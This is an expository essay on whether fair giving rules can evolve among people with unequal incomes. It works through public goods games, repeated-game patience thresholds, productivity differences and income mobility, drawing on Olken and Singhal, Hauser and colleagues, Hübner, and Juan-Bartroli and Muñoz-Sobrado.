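# Can fair giving rules evolve among people with unequal incomes?

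## The games, the giving rules and the question

A contribution norm, or giving rule, is a shared understanding of how much each member of a group should give to a common purpose, depending on income. Villagers who mend their own road need such a rule, as do farmers who share an irrigation system and states that pay into a joint rescue fund. Economists, biologists and psychologists study these rules mostly through small games in which players with different incomes decide how much to put into a common pot. They can use game theory to work out which rules self-interested people could keep. It is harder to work out which rules people would arrive at if nobody could dictate one, and that question belongs as much to the study of learning and cultural change as to game theory.

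In 2002 the district government gave a village in Central Java, Indonesia, 29 drums of raw asphalt to resurface a road, but the village still needed gravel, sand and labour. The economists Olken and Singhal, one of whom was staying there, describe in *Informal Taxation* (2011) how the village raised the rest. The village head called a neighbourhood meeting and, together with the neighbourhood head and a school teacher, told each household in turn what it would contribute. Poorer households owed a few days of labour, wealthier ones owed money, and the wealthiest owed the most. Nobody named a penalty for refusing, but the whole neighbourhood had heard what each household owed.

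Olken and Singhal then used household surveys from ten countries, including Albania, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Zambia. Wherever the surveys recorded how much households paid towards roads, schools and water systems, those that spent more overall paid more, but it was a smaller share of their spending. *Informal taxation in rural Kenya*, a study for the International Growth Centre, found the same pattern.

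These payments are not simply voluntary. When Olken and Singhal asked Indonesian households who decides which of them should take part, 8% said that they decide for themselves and 81% said that a local leader decides. Still, the village head has no court to enforce these decisions, only the opinion of the neighbours. Young (2015) allows in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that in a small, close-knit group one prominent person may steer everybody to a new norm, at some risk to that person's own standing. But a leader cannot easily make a village keep a rule that its members would rather abandon. The ten countries also have no leader in common, so their giving rules may share that shape because village heads reason alike, because richer households influence the leaders, or because of how people copy, learn and refuse.

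### Four ways to share a burden

The usual way to sort giving rules is by the share of income that people give, and by whether that share rises or falls with income. The figures below are for two households with incomes of 100 and 300.

| Rule | Share of income given | Household on 100 | Household on 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | The same at every income | 10 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| Regressive | Falls as income rises | 10 (10%) | 20 (6.7%) |
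| Progressive | Rises with income | 10 (10%) | 45 (15%) |
| Equal-amounts | Falls as income rises, since everyone gives the same sum | 10 (10%) | 10 (3.3%) |

The equal-amounts rule is therefore one regressive rule. Giving can be regressive even when the poor pay less money than the rich, as happens in the ten countries.

Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics*, use these labels differently. In their rules, a member whose income is a fraction w of the group's total gives a share w^β of that income. They call a rule regressive when β is between 0 and 1, proportional when it is 1 and progressive when it is above 1. Suppose a rich member has 0.75 of the group's income and a poor member has 0.25. At β = 1, the rich member gives 75% of their income and the poor member 25%, which is steeply progressive by the table above. At β =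 0.5, which counts as regressive in the paper, the shares are 87% and 50%. All members give the same share only at β = 0, where everyone gives everything. The paper's payoff equations use this formula, so its findings about regressive norms apply to norms that are mildly progressive by the table above.

Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, note that in a group of identical people, equality, equity (giving in line with one's means or benefits) and efficiency (everyone giving as much as possible) can all lead to the same giving rule. When members differ, the principles lead to different rules. Under equality, everyone gives the same sum. Under equity, everyone gives the same share of their income, or perhaps the rich give a larger share. People can interpret either principle in their own favour. Governments often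 choose proportional rules. Reuben and Riedl cite European Union fishing cutbacks in proportion to fleet size, the Kyoto Protocol's carbon cuts in proportion to 1990 emissions, and a eurozone rescue fund to which states contribute in proportion to their capital in the European Central Bank.

They also require more of a norm than a regular pattern of payments. People must be aware of a rule and find it normatively appealing, and enough of them must follow it, out of conviction or fear of sanctions. The survey figures from ten countries are therefore evidence of regressive giving, but only weak evidence that villagers think it is right. A village head with some other principle in mind, such as "everyone does what they can", could have produced the same figures.

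### A pot that grows with every gift

In a linear public goods game each player receives an income e, puts some part c of it into a common pot and keeps the rest. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor r and splits the result equally among the n players, whatever each of them gave. Player i ends the round with

πᵢ = eᵢ − cᵢ + r(c₁ + … + cₙ)/n

that is, the income kept plus an equal share of the multiplied pot. The game poses a dilemma whenever r is larger than 1 and smaller than n.

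Game A has two players, with incomes of 75 and 25, and a multiplier of 1.6. It is one of the treatments in an experiment reported in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019). Each unit given to the pot becomes 1.6 units, and each player gets 0.8 of them. So the giver loses 0.2 on every unit while the pair gains 0.6. If both players give everything, the pot of 100 becomes 160 and each gets 80, so the rich player gains 5 and the poor player gains 55.

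Each player can gain by holding back. If the poor player gives all 25, the rich player ends with 80 by giving all 75, but with 95 (75 plus half of 40) by giving nothing. If the rich player gives all 75, the poor player ends with 80 by giving all 25, but with 85 by giving nothing. Each player loses 0.2 units for every unit they give, whatever the other does, so giving nothing is always the best reply. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone, and the only one in a single round of Game A is for both players to give nothing. They then finish with the 75 and 25 they started with, without the 60 extra units they could have created.

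### A target that must be met

The benefit of many shared projects does not grow smoothly with each gift; a half-built bridge, for example, is useless. In a threshold public goods game, everybody receives a fixed reward if total giving reaches a set level, and no reward otherwise. Players keep whatever they did not give, but their gifts are lost if the total falls short.

Game B comes from *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023). One player has 36 units and the other has 12. If together they give at least 24, each receives 20. Suppose the rich player gives 18 and the poor player gives 6. If either gives less, the total falls below 24 and both lose the 20. Giving more brings no extra benefit. Neither player gains by changing their contribution, so this is an equilibrium even if they play only once and make no promises.

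Players give whole units, and any split that adds up to exactly 24 is an equilibrium as long as neither player gives more than they own or more than the reward is worth. The poor player has only 12, and the rich player would not give more than 20 to get 20, so the splits range from 12 each to 20 from the rich player and 4 from the poor player. That makes nine equilibria. Both players giving nothing is a tenth, because the poor player cannot reach 24 alone and the rich player would have to give 24 for a reward of 20.

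All nine successful splits leave the pair with a total of 64, compared with 48 before giving. The surplus, meaning the group's total payoff minus its total income, is 16 in every case, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one split over another. Moving from one split to another means that one player gives less and the other gives that much more. Both players want the target met, but each would like the other to contribute more towards it.

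In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) regard full giving as the natural focal point of Game A, because it creates the largest surplus and leaves both players with equal payoffs. A focal point is an outcome that stands out to both players without discussion. Their linear game with unequal incomes is Game A on a smaller scale, with incomes of 36 and 12 and a multiplier of 1.6. In the threshold game, by contrast, they expect the rich to lean towards equal amounts and the poor towards equal shares.

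The next table shows what the two players give under each rule, with the percentage of income in brackets, and what they end the round with. In Game B the players must give 24 in total. In Game A the rules set how players divide the total but not how large it is, so the table uses 50, the most that the equal-amounts rule can raise before the poor player runs out of money. The progressive row shows the steepest split that leaves the rich player at least as well off as when nobody gives.

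| Rule | Game A: rich gives | Game A: poor gives | Game A: rich and poor end with | Game B: rich gives | Game B: poor gives | Game B: rich and poor end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-amounts | 25 (33%) | 25 (100%) | 90 and 40 | 12 (33%) | 12 (100%) | 44 and 20 |
| Milder regressive | 30 (40%) | 20 (80%) | 85 and 45 | 15 (42%) | 9 (75%) | 41 and 23 |
| Proportional | 37.5 (50%) | 12.5 (50%) | 77.5 and 52.5 | 18 (50%) | 6 (50%) | 38 and 26 |
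| Progressive | 40 (53%) | 10 (40%) | 75 and 55 | 20 (56%) | 4 (33%) | 36 and 28 |
| Nobody gives | 0 | 0 | 75 and 25 | 0 | 0 | 36 and 12 |

Full giving in Game A (75 and 25) is also a proportional rule, with the share set at 100%. Compared with keeping everything, the rich player gains only 2.5 from proportional giving in Game A and 2 in Game B, while the poor player gains 27.5 and 14.

### What repetition makes possible

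Neighbours who build a road this year will have to repair it in a few years, and that changes their incentives. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, called the discount factor. At δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. The mathematics is the same if δ instead represents impatience, with a payoff in the next round counting for 0.9 of the same payoff now.

When the game is repeated, players can make their giving depend on what others have done. The simplest way is the grim strategy, which is to keep the rule until someone breaks it and then never give again. In Game A, each unit a player gives costs them 0.2 a round, and each unit their partner gives earns them 0.8. A player is therefore better off under the rule than without it as long as their own gift is less than four times their partner's. A player who cheats gains once but loses the benefit of the rule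 in every later round, so cheating leaves them worse off if the discount factor δ is high enough. A rule's patience threshold is the lowest discount factor at which every member does best by keeping the rule, and it varies from rule to rule.

The arrangements that pass include the equal-amounts split, the milder regressive split, the proportional split, full giving, and even one in which the rich player gives only 3 and the poor player 2. The progressive split of 40 and 10 is exactly on the boundary. The general result is called the folk theorem, because it circulated among game theorists for years before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a well-known version. Roughly, it covers any average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of play and that leave each of them better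 off than the worst the others can force on them. If the players are patient enough, those payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game. In Game A, the worst payoff that can be forced on the rich player is 75, and on the poor player 25, since nobody can stop them from keeping their own income.

Repetition gives the players more options in Game B too. For example, they could alternate between a round in which the rich player pays all 24 and a round in which each pays 12, which averages out to the proportional split over time. In both games, giving nothing for ever remains an equilibrium. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang considered only subgame perfect equilibria, in which no player gains by deviating even after someone else has deviated, and still found infinitely many in every version of their games.

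The folk theorem shows that self-interested people on unequal incomes could keep a giving rule without a tax collector, but it is close to useless for predicting which rule they will keep, or whether they will keep any. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* argues more generally that cooperation is feasible at any scale of society, and that the basic difficulty that remains is selecting among the many possible ways of arranging it. The game theorist Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, goes further and proposes that fairness norms evolved because our ancestors needed a device for picking one efficient equilibrium out of infinitely many. Even if Binmore is right, we still need to explain why the device would pick equal shares over equal amounts, or the reverse.

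### How people could settle on a rule

Young traces the modern approach to David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century about two men rowing a boat in time without having promised each other anything. In this tradition, a norm is an equilibrium that people reach by trial and error. The models differ mostly in how the trial and error works.

One possibility is that people copy whoever is doing well, without needing to understand why a strategy works. Strategies that earn more than average then spread and the others die out. Replicator dynamics is the standard mathematical model of this process. Imitation is harder to apply when incomes differ. Under the equal-amounts rule in Game B, both players give 12, and the rich player ends up with 44 and the poor player with 20. The poor player has nothing to copy, because both already give the same amount. For games with distinct roles, Young therefore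 describes models that draw the players from separate populations, one for each role.

People can also learn by comparing their current strategy with alternatives. In the simulations by Hauser and colleagues, players occasionally pick another strategy at random and work out what it would have earned them in the same position. The more it would have earned, the more likely they are to switch. Modellers call this introspection dynamics. It suits unequal groups because rich and poor players don't have to compare themselves with each other. Its weakness is that players consider only changes they can make alone.

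Selection may instead act on whole groups. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado suppose that groups that fail to keep up cooperation are less likely to survive or to be imitated by other groups. The rule that the most groups can keep then becomes the common one, even if no individual compared two rules. This requires groups to stay different from each other even as people move between them and mix. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* lists forces that could preserve these differences, such as conformity to the local majority or punishment of those who break local standards.

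In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used models and an experiment to test the two most popular explanations of cooperation, repeated interactions and competition between groups. They found that neither reliably supports cooperation on its own. An account of how a giving rule prevails has to explain both why people give at all and why they give in the proportions the rule sets.

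### Emerging and persisting

"Can a fair rule evolve?" combines two questions with separate answers: whether the rule can emerge and whether it can persist. A rule emerges if people reach it after starting without it, either because nobody was giving or because everybody had a different idea of what to give. A rule persists if, once people follow it, it withstands mistakes, deliberate violations and changes of income. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2024) organise *Norm Dynamics*, their review of research on social norms, along similar lines. They discuss how children learn rules and how behaviour spreads through networks under emergence, and mostly punishment and the internalising of norms under maintenance.

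In Game B, the proportional split of 18 and 6 persists in the sense that neither player gains by abandoning it alone. But if the same pair starts by giving nothing, they will stay there as long as each player only makes changes that bring an immediate benefit. A rich player who gives 18 loses all 18, and no other gift by one player alone benefits the giver. The pair can only leave this state through an accident or a gamble, and the rule they reach depends on the first gift. If the rich player happens to give 18, the poor player's best response is 6, which produces the proportional rule. If the rich player happens to give 12, the best response is 12, and they give equal amounts.

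Mistakes can also undo a rule. If the rich player slips from giving 18 to 15 and the poor player sensibly covers the gap by giving 9, the two may stay there, and a proportional rule has become regressive without either player objecting. In Game A under the grim strategy, a single slip ends all giving for good. Hauser and colleagues accordingly found that the grim strategy matters little in simulations where players make errors, although it determines whether full cooperation is feasible. Theorists call a convention stochastically stable if a learning process with very rare mistakes spends most of its time there, which is a demanding standard of persistence.

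Changes in income also test a rule. If the rich player in Game B drops from 36 to 30 and both players keep giving half, they raise 15 and 6, a total of 21, and lose the reward. To keep equal shares, they would have to agree on a new share of about 57%. The equal-amounts rule would still work at 12 each. But if the poor player loses a single unit of income, equal amounts become impossible, while equal shares need only a small adjustment.

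Real norms can be very slow to respond to changed circumstances. Young gives the example of retirement in the United States, where a change in the law in the early 1960s made it cost people almost nothing to retire at 62 instead of 65, yet the bulge of retirements at 65 lasted well into the 1990s. When norms do shift, they tend to shift suddenly. Foot binding, customary in China for centuries, almost disappeared within a generation. Norms about village payments in Kenya may also be slow to change. The charity GiveDirectly paid poor households there almost $1,000 each over eight months, and the IGC study found no significant effect on how much they paid towards common projects or on whether they took part. The rule may have held despite the change in income, or the neighbours may not have counted a one-time windfall as income, in which case the transfers did not test the rule.

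## The rule the richest member will keep when incomes are fixed

On one view, a giving rule lasts only if no member does better by dropping it, whether the group arrived at it by copying, by bargaining or because somebody announced it. When incomes stay the same from round to round, the richest member usually has the most reason to drop the rule. Under most rules the richest member gives the most money, and so saves the most by giving nothing. The richest member also has less to fear from retaliation, because poorer neighbours have little to withhold. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado prove a version of this for their own family of rules, showing that if the richest type finds it worthwhile to keep the rule, so does everyone poorer.

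The view assumes very little, since it doesn't require people to care about fairness or a village head to enforce anything. It also yields exact numbers, which make it easy to see where it succeeds and fails.

### What a gift buys

Take a linear public goods game in which a player gives c each round, the other members together give C, and everyone follows the grim strategy. Suppose this player considers cheating. Any shortfall ends all giving, so a cheat may as well give nothing. Holding back c units saves c but shrinks the player's share of the pot by (r/n)c. The gain in this round is therefore

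(1 − r/n) × c

From the next round on nobody gives, and the player is left with only their income. If everyone had kept the rule, the player would have had that income, plus a share of the others' gifts, minus the net cost of their own gift. So each later round brings a loss of

(r/n) × C − (1 − r/n) × c

The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The player keeps the rule if the gain now is no larger than the loss per later round times the number of later rounds:

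(1 − r/n) × c ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × [(r/n) × C − (1 − r/n) × c]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and moving the terms with c to one side leaves a much simpler condition:

δ × (r/n) × C ≥ (1 − r/n) × c

The right-hand side is what the player's gift costs them in this round. The left-hand side is what the others' gifts will be worth to the player in the next round, scaled down by the chance that there is no next round. In effect, each member gives now so that the others will give next time.

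Hauser and colleagues derive this condition for full giving, where everyone contributes their whole income. They also prove that if the grim strategy cannot sustain full giving, no other strategy can, because once all giving ends, a player gets only their own income, the lowest payoff the others can force on them. The threat is also credible, since a player whose partners give nothing does best by giving nothing too.

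Most real rules require people to give only part of their income. *Reciprocity and inequality in social dilemmas* (Hübner, 2025) extends the proof to partial gifts and to strategies that involve chance. As a result, incomes do not appear in the condition and only limit how much each person can give. A rich member is hard to hold to a rule because it requires a large gift from them. If a rule requires the same gift from everyone, everyone is equally tempted to break it.

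### The ceiling in Game A

In Game A, r/n is 0.8, so each unit given costs the giver 0.2. For the rich player the condition becomes δ × 0.8 × (poor gift) ≥ 0.2 × (rich gift), or

rich gift ≤ 4 × δ × poor gift

The same formula with the roles swapped limits the poor player's gift. The rich player has three times the income, so under a proportional rule they must always give three times as much as the poor player, which meets the condition 3 ≤ 4δ only when δ is at least 0.75. The thresholds in the table are calculated from the published condition, not quoted from the papers.

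| Rule | Rich gives | Poor gives | Rich gift ÷ poor gift | Patience threshold | Surplus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 25 (33%) | 25 (100%) | 1 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Milder regressive | 30 (40%) | 20 (80%) | 1.5 | 0.375 | 30 |
| Regressive, larger gifts | 50 (67%) | 25 (100%) | 2 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Proportional, half of income | 37.5 (50%) | 12.5 (50%) | 3 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Proportional, all income | 75 (100%) | 25 (100%) | 3 | 0.75 | 60 |
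| Mildly progressive | 70 (93%) | 20 (80%) | 3.5 | 0.875 | 54 |
| Rich gives all, poor gives half | 75 (100%) | 12.5 (50%) | 6 | None | 52.5 |

Adding up payoffs confirms these numbers. At δ = 0.75 the game lasts four rounds on average. Under full giving, the rich player gets 80 a round, or 320 in total. If they cheat at once, they get 95 in the first round and 75 in each of the other three, which is also 320. At δ = 0.5 the game lasts two rounds on average. With gifts of 50 and 25, the rich player gets 85 a round, or 170 in total. If they cheat at once, they get 95 and then 75, which is also 170. In the last row the rich player would end every round with 70, less than the 75 they have without any rule, so they would not keep it however patient they were.

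When δ is below 0.25, the pair can't sustain any giving, because each player's gift would have to be smaller than the other's. When δ is between 0.25 and 0.75, the most productive rule they can keep has the poor player giving all 25 and the rich player giving 100 × δ. At δ = 0.5, the rich player gives 50 and the surplus is 45, compared with 60 under full giving. This rule is regressive, since the rich player gives 67% of their income and the poor player gives 100%.

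Asking for smaller gifts doesn't lower the patience that the proportional rule requires. Gifts of 3 and 1 have the same ratio as gifts of 75 and 25, so they have the same threshold of 0.75. Below that threshold, the pair can keep only regressive rules. Above it, they can also keep mildly progressive rules, but these are never the most productive, because the pair can then keep full giving too.

The same kind of limit applies in larger groups. Suppose nine households have an income of 100, one has 300, and the multiplier is 3. If each of the nine gives g, the rich household will give at most 3.86 × δ × g. It will match the amount each of the others gives only if δ is at least about 0.26, and match their share of income only if δ is at least about 0.78. At levels of patience between these values, the others can get the rich household to give more money than each of them gives, but only a smaller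 share of its income. Olken and Singhal found this pattern in ten countries. Their finding is modest support for the view, since rich households with influence over the village head could produce the same pattern.

### A ceiling is not yet a prediction

The condition limits how much the rich player will give, but it does not explain why they would give that much. At δ = 0.5, the rich player's gift can be between half and twice the poor player's gift. The rich player would most like to give 12.5 while the poor player gives 25, which leaves the rich player with 92.5 and the poor player with 30. If the rich player gives 50 instead, they finish with 85 and 60. Both players prefer either arrangement to no giving, and neither gains by abandoning it.

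Two ways of closing this gap lead to different rules. If the groups that create the most surplus grow or attract imitators, the rule should be at the ceiling. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado suppose instead that the rule the most groups can keep becomes the common one. In Game A that is the equal-amounts rule, which has the lowest threshold in the table.

This holds beyond Game A. Hübner proves that in any linear game, one ratio of gifts can be sustained with less patience than any other, and that this ratio doesn't depend on incomes. When a unit from any member does the same good, the ratio is one to one and the patience threshold is (n − r)/(r × (n − 1)), which gives 0.25 in Game A. Intuitively, the member who gives the most relative to the others is the first to be tempted to stop giving, and with equal gifts no member gives more than the others.

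Giving equal amounts is the easiest rule to keep, but it can achieve very little because nobody can give more than the poorest member has. If the poor player in Game A had an income of 5 instead of 25, the rule could produce a surplus of at most 6. A group that wanted more would have to ask the rich to give more, and it would need to be more patient to keep that rule.

Hauser and colleagues instead fix the rule at full giving and vary the incomes. In a linear game where all members' gifts are equally effective, any level of patience that sustains full giving under some income split also sustains it under equal incomes. Extreme inequality makes full giving impossible to sustain. With Game A's multiplier, no δ is high enough once one player has 80% of the income, because the other player has too little to withhold for the threat to work.

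### When one member's gifts do more good

A unit from the rich and a unit from the poor often do different amounts of good, though so far they have counted the same. For example, a household with a lorry can contribute more to a road in a day than one with a shovel. Hauser and colleagues allow for this by giving each player i a separate multiplier rᵢ, which they call productivity.

With two players, full giving requires δ to be at least (2 − r₁)e₁/(r₂e₂) for the first player and at least (2 − r₂)e₂/(r₁e₁) for the second. Moving income to the first player raises the first number and lowers the second. The pair needs the least patience when the two numbers are equal, which happens at

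e₁/e₂ = √[ r₂(2 − r₂) / (r₁(2 − r₁)) ]

With equal productivities this gives equal incomes. If the productivities are 1.9 and 1.3, as in some treatments of their experiment, the formula gives the more productive player about 69% of the income. Full giving then needs a δ of only 0.17, compared with 0.37 when incomes are equal and 0.23 when the more productive player has 75 and the other has 25. If the less productive player has the 75, full giving is impossible at any δ, because that player would end each round with 72.5, less than the 75 they started with. In the experiment, pairs also gave much more when the richer player was the more productive one than when the poorer player was.

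These differences also determine which giving rules a pair with fixed incomes can keep. A rich player with a productivity of 1.9 gets back 0.95 of each unit they give, so they lose only 0.05 on each. They will give up to 13 × δ times as much as the poor player, and progressive rules become possible once δ is above 0.23. A rich player with a productivity of 1.3 gets back only 0.65 and will give at most 2.7 × δ times as much as the poor player. That is always less than the three times a proportional rule requires, so even the most patient pair couldn't keep such a rule, however small the share.

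The prediction of regressive giving therefore depends on who is productive as well as who is rich. It would be strongest where the project mostly needs something money doesn't buy well, and weakest where the rich own the tools it needs.

*Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis of incomes to groups of any size. It distinguishes resilience, which means that full giving survives at the lowest possible δ, from efficiency, which means that the group's total payoff is as large as possible at a given δ. Both goals favour giving more income to more productive members, but efficiency favours it more strongly. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and δ = 0.5, the resilient split is about 69 to 31 and yields a total payoff of about 171, while the efficient split of about 87 to 13 yields 182.

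The efficient split moves income to the more productive player until that player is only just willing to keep giving, so any fall in δ ends full giving. Hübner and colleagues prove that the efficient split is more unequal than the resilient one by any measure of inequality, with two exceptions. The two splits are the same when δ is already at the lowest level that allows full giving, and when everyone is equally productive, every split that allows full giving is equally efficient. The efficient split can even leave the least productive members with no income, which the resilient split never does.

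A member with no income can still be better off than under equal incomes. Hauser and colleagues give an example with three players whose productivities are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1 and whose incomes add up to 1. At δ = 0.5, full giving with equal incomes gives each player a payoff of 0.61. If the first player receives four fifths of the income, the second one fifth and the third none, all three get 0.87, but the third then depends entirely on the other two to keep giving.

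The resilient split depends on group size as much as on productivity. Hübner and colleagues consider three players with productivities of 2.999, 2.699 and 2.499. In a group of three, a player with a productivity of 3 would lose nothing by giving, and the first player is just below that. The resilient split gives nearly all the income to this player, and full giving needs a δ of only 0.005. Adding a second copy of each player makes the resilient incomes almost equal and raises the required δ to 0.238. In a large group, each person gets back only a small part of their own gift, so differences in productivity barely change how much they lose by giving. In the learning simulations, the income split with the highest payoffs fell between the resilient one and the efficient one.

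Villages don't distribute incomes to make it easier to cooperate on a road. The results still apply to giving rules because Hübner proved that the most resilient split of income is also the most resilient ratio of gifts, whatever people earn. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the easiest rule to keep has the more productive player giving about 2.2 times as much as the other, even if the more productive player is poorer.

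### What the argument takes for granted

The case for regressive rules depends on the linear game. In Game B, a rich player who cheats loses the reward in the same round, so every successful split is stable even if the players don't care about future rounds. This includes the progressive split of 20 and 4. Hauser and colleagues exclude threshold games of this kind from their framework because cooperation in them doesn't depend on repetition. Their case for regressive rules therefore gives little basis for predicting how people will share the cost of a project that has to reach a fixed target.

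The condition also treats money as equally valuable at every income, but an extra unit probably matters less to someone who already has many. This makes cheating slightly less attractive, because the one-off gain comes on top of a good round and the later losses come in poorer ones. If the rich player in Game A values money by its logarithm, a common assumption in economics, the threshold for full giving falls from 0.75 to about 0.73. No such adjustment makes a rule acceptable if it leaves the rich player with less than the 75 they would have without it.

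Punishment makes a much bigger difference. In the model, the others can respond to cheating only by stopping their own giving. If a rich player who cheated in Game A also lost standing or business worth 10 units in every later round, that would be enough to sustain full giving at δ = 0.5. A loss of 20 a round would even sustain the rule under which the rich player gives everything and the poor player half, although the rich player would be better off if the rule had never existed. In the Javanese village the whole neighbourhood knew what each household owed, so a household that refused to give could easily have lost more than the gifts it would have received. Regressive giving in such a place would need some further explanation.

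Another assumption is that people give out of the current round's income. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) examines gifts that vary over time. Without savings, varying the gifts cannot increase the largest surplus that a group can sustain, so 45 is the limit in Game A at δ = 0.5. However, it can change who pays. For example, the rich player could give 50 alone in the first round, before the pair settles into gifts of 50 and 25. That uses up the rich player's entire gain from the arrangement, leaving them just willing to take part.

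Savings raise the limit whenever a group is patient enough to sustain some giving but not full giving. In the model, interest exactly offsets the players' impatience, so at δ = 0.5 savings double every round. If the poor player gives 12.5 in the first round and saves the other 12.5, they can give 37.5 in every later round from their income and the interest, while the rich player gives 75 throughout. The rich player then gets 70 in the first round and 90 in each later one, which is worth as much to them as cheating. Because the savings give the poor player more to withhold, both players can give the full value of their incomes over time, at a level of patience that would otherwise allow only a regressive rule. An interest rate of 100% a round is unrealistic, and poor households are often the least able to save.

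Finally, the rich player in these calculations knows that they will stay rich for the whole game. They weigh the cost of a large gift only against the gifts they receive from a poorer partner, not against the chance of becoming the poorer partner themselves.

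## When rich and poor can change places

The farmer with the best harvest in a village this year may have the worst one next year. A rich member who knows this has a reason to keep a generous rule, since they may one day benefit from it. That reason is missing from the fixed-income argument. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado draw on Milton Friedman, who distinguished temporary differences in income from lasting differences in status. They add income mobility, the chance that rich and poor members change places from one round to the next, to a repeated game and ask which giving rule would win out over time. Their study is the most direct attempt to derive a giving rule for unequal incomes from selection.

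Suppose the players in Game A may swap incomes after each round, so that one of them always has 75 and the other 25, and the rule sets one gift for whoever is rich and another for whoever is poor. With fixed incomes, a rich player who cheats on full giving gains 15 once and then loses only 5 a round. If each player instead has an even chance of being rich or poor in each later round, the cheater averages 50 a round instead of 80, a loss of 30. Mobility therefore lowers the patience threshold from 0.75 to 0.33.

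The next table applies the same calculation to five ways of raising 50 units.

| Rich gives | Poor gives | Threshold, fixed incomes | Threshold, 10% chance of swapping | Threshold, 50% chance of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (33%) | 25 (100%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 (40%) | 20 (80%) | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 37.5 (50%) | 12.5 (50%) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 40 (53%) | 10 (40%) | None | 0.59 | 0.35 |
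| 50 (67%) | 0 | None | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Mobility makes progressive rules possible, even one under which the poor player pays nothing. It doesn't make the equal-amounts rule easier to keep, because both players gain 15 a round from that rule in either position. The equal-amounts rule is still the easiest to keep, but at a δ of 0.5 a pair with an even chance of swapping could keep any rule in the table, while a pair with fixed incomes could keep only the two regressive ones.

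In Game B, mobility makes it possible to sustain a rule that no rich player with a secure income would accept, in which whoever is rich pays the whole 24. Both players then end the round with 32, while a rich player who refuses keeps 36. Refusing therefore gains them 4 this round. After that, they get no reward and have an even chance of being poor, so they average 24 a round instead of 32. They will pay if δ is at least 0.33.

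### A pot that does not grow

In Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado's model nothing multiplies the pot. A group of N members pools its gifts and divides them equally, so a member with income w who gives the share x ends the round with

πᵢ = wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) + (x₁w₁ + … + x_Nw_N)/N

Incomes are fractions of the group's total. Giving redistributes money without creating any, and it benefits the group only because an extra unit is worth more to a person who has little. Formally, each member's utility u rises with the amount they end up with, but more and more slowly. Their giving rule is therefore a form of insurance against being poor.

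Three numbers describe the group and its rule:

- The mobility parameter m runs from 0 to 1. After each round, a member keeps their place in the income ranking with probability 1 − m, and with probability m draws a place at random from all N, possibly the same one. With two members, m = 1 means a 50% chance of swapping.
- The inequality parameter α sets the gaps between incomes. Each place in the ranking brings e^α times the income of the place below it, so α = 0 means equal incomes. With two members, α = 1 gives incomes of about 0.73 and 0.27.
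- The parameter β sets the rule, under which a member with income w gives the share w^β.

The set of incomes stays the same, but who holds each income can change. The paper notes that, unrealistically, the poorest member is as likely to jump to the top as to move up one place.

Members follow the grim strategy. To find out whether they will keep a rule, one has to compare three values for a member in place i. The value of keeping the rule is

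V_keep(i) = u(what i has under the rule) + δ × [(1 − m) × V_keep(i) + m × average V_keep]

The part in brackets is what the member can expect from the next round on. With probability 1 − m they are in the same place, and otherwise they are in a random one. A member who breaks the rule keeps their whole income, collects a share of what the others gave, and then lives in a group where nobody gives:

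V_break(i) = u(income + share of the others' gifts) + δ × [(1 − m) × V_none(i) + m × average V_none]

The value of living without a rule, V_none, has the same form, but u(income) replaces the utility of what the member has under the rule. The patience threshold is the δ at which the richest member finds keeping and breaking the rule equally good.

Suppose incomes are 0.75 and 0.25 of the total, as in Game A, utility is logarithmic and mobility is full. If both members give everything, each ends with 0.5. A rich member who cheats has 0.75 plus half of 0.25, or 0.875, and gains ln(0.875/0.5) = 0.560 in utility. From then on, the member has an even chance of 0.75 or 0.25 each round. This gamble is worth as much as a certain 0.433, so expected utility is 0.144 lower each round than with a certain 0.5. Cheating brings no net gain if 0.144 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.560, which requires δ to be at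 least 0.80.

### What mobility and inequality do

Without mobility, members won't keep such a rule in this model, however patient they are, because the richest would get 0.5 a round forever instead of 0.75. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado find that any positive amount of mobility makes the rule possible if members are patient enough, and that more mobility always lowers the patience required. In the example, the minimum δ is 0.97 when members have a 5% chance of swapping each round, 0.94 at 10%, 0.87 at 25% and 0.80 at 50%. A δ of 0.97 corresponds to a game of about 33 rounds, so a group with little mobility needs a very long horizon.

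The jump from impossible to possible at m = 0 depends on the pot not growing. The paper describes its set-up as equivalent to a linear public goods game with a multiplier, but in Game A, which has a multiplier of 1.6, the rich player gains 5 a round from full giving without ever changing places. The model shows that self-interested people with secure incomes won't insure those below them, but not that they would refuse to help build something both groups use, such as a road.

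To isolate the effects of inequality, Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado hold this round's incomes fixed and widen the gaps from the next round on. If β is at most 1, wider gaps never raise the threshold. If β is above 1, the threshold tends to rise at first, because the rich have to give more, and then to fall, because being poor without a rule becomes so unpleasant. Inequality is more likely to help in more mobile groups.

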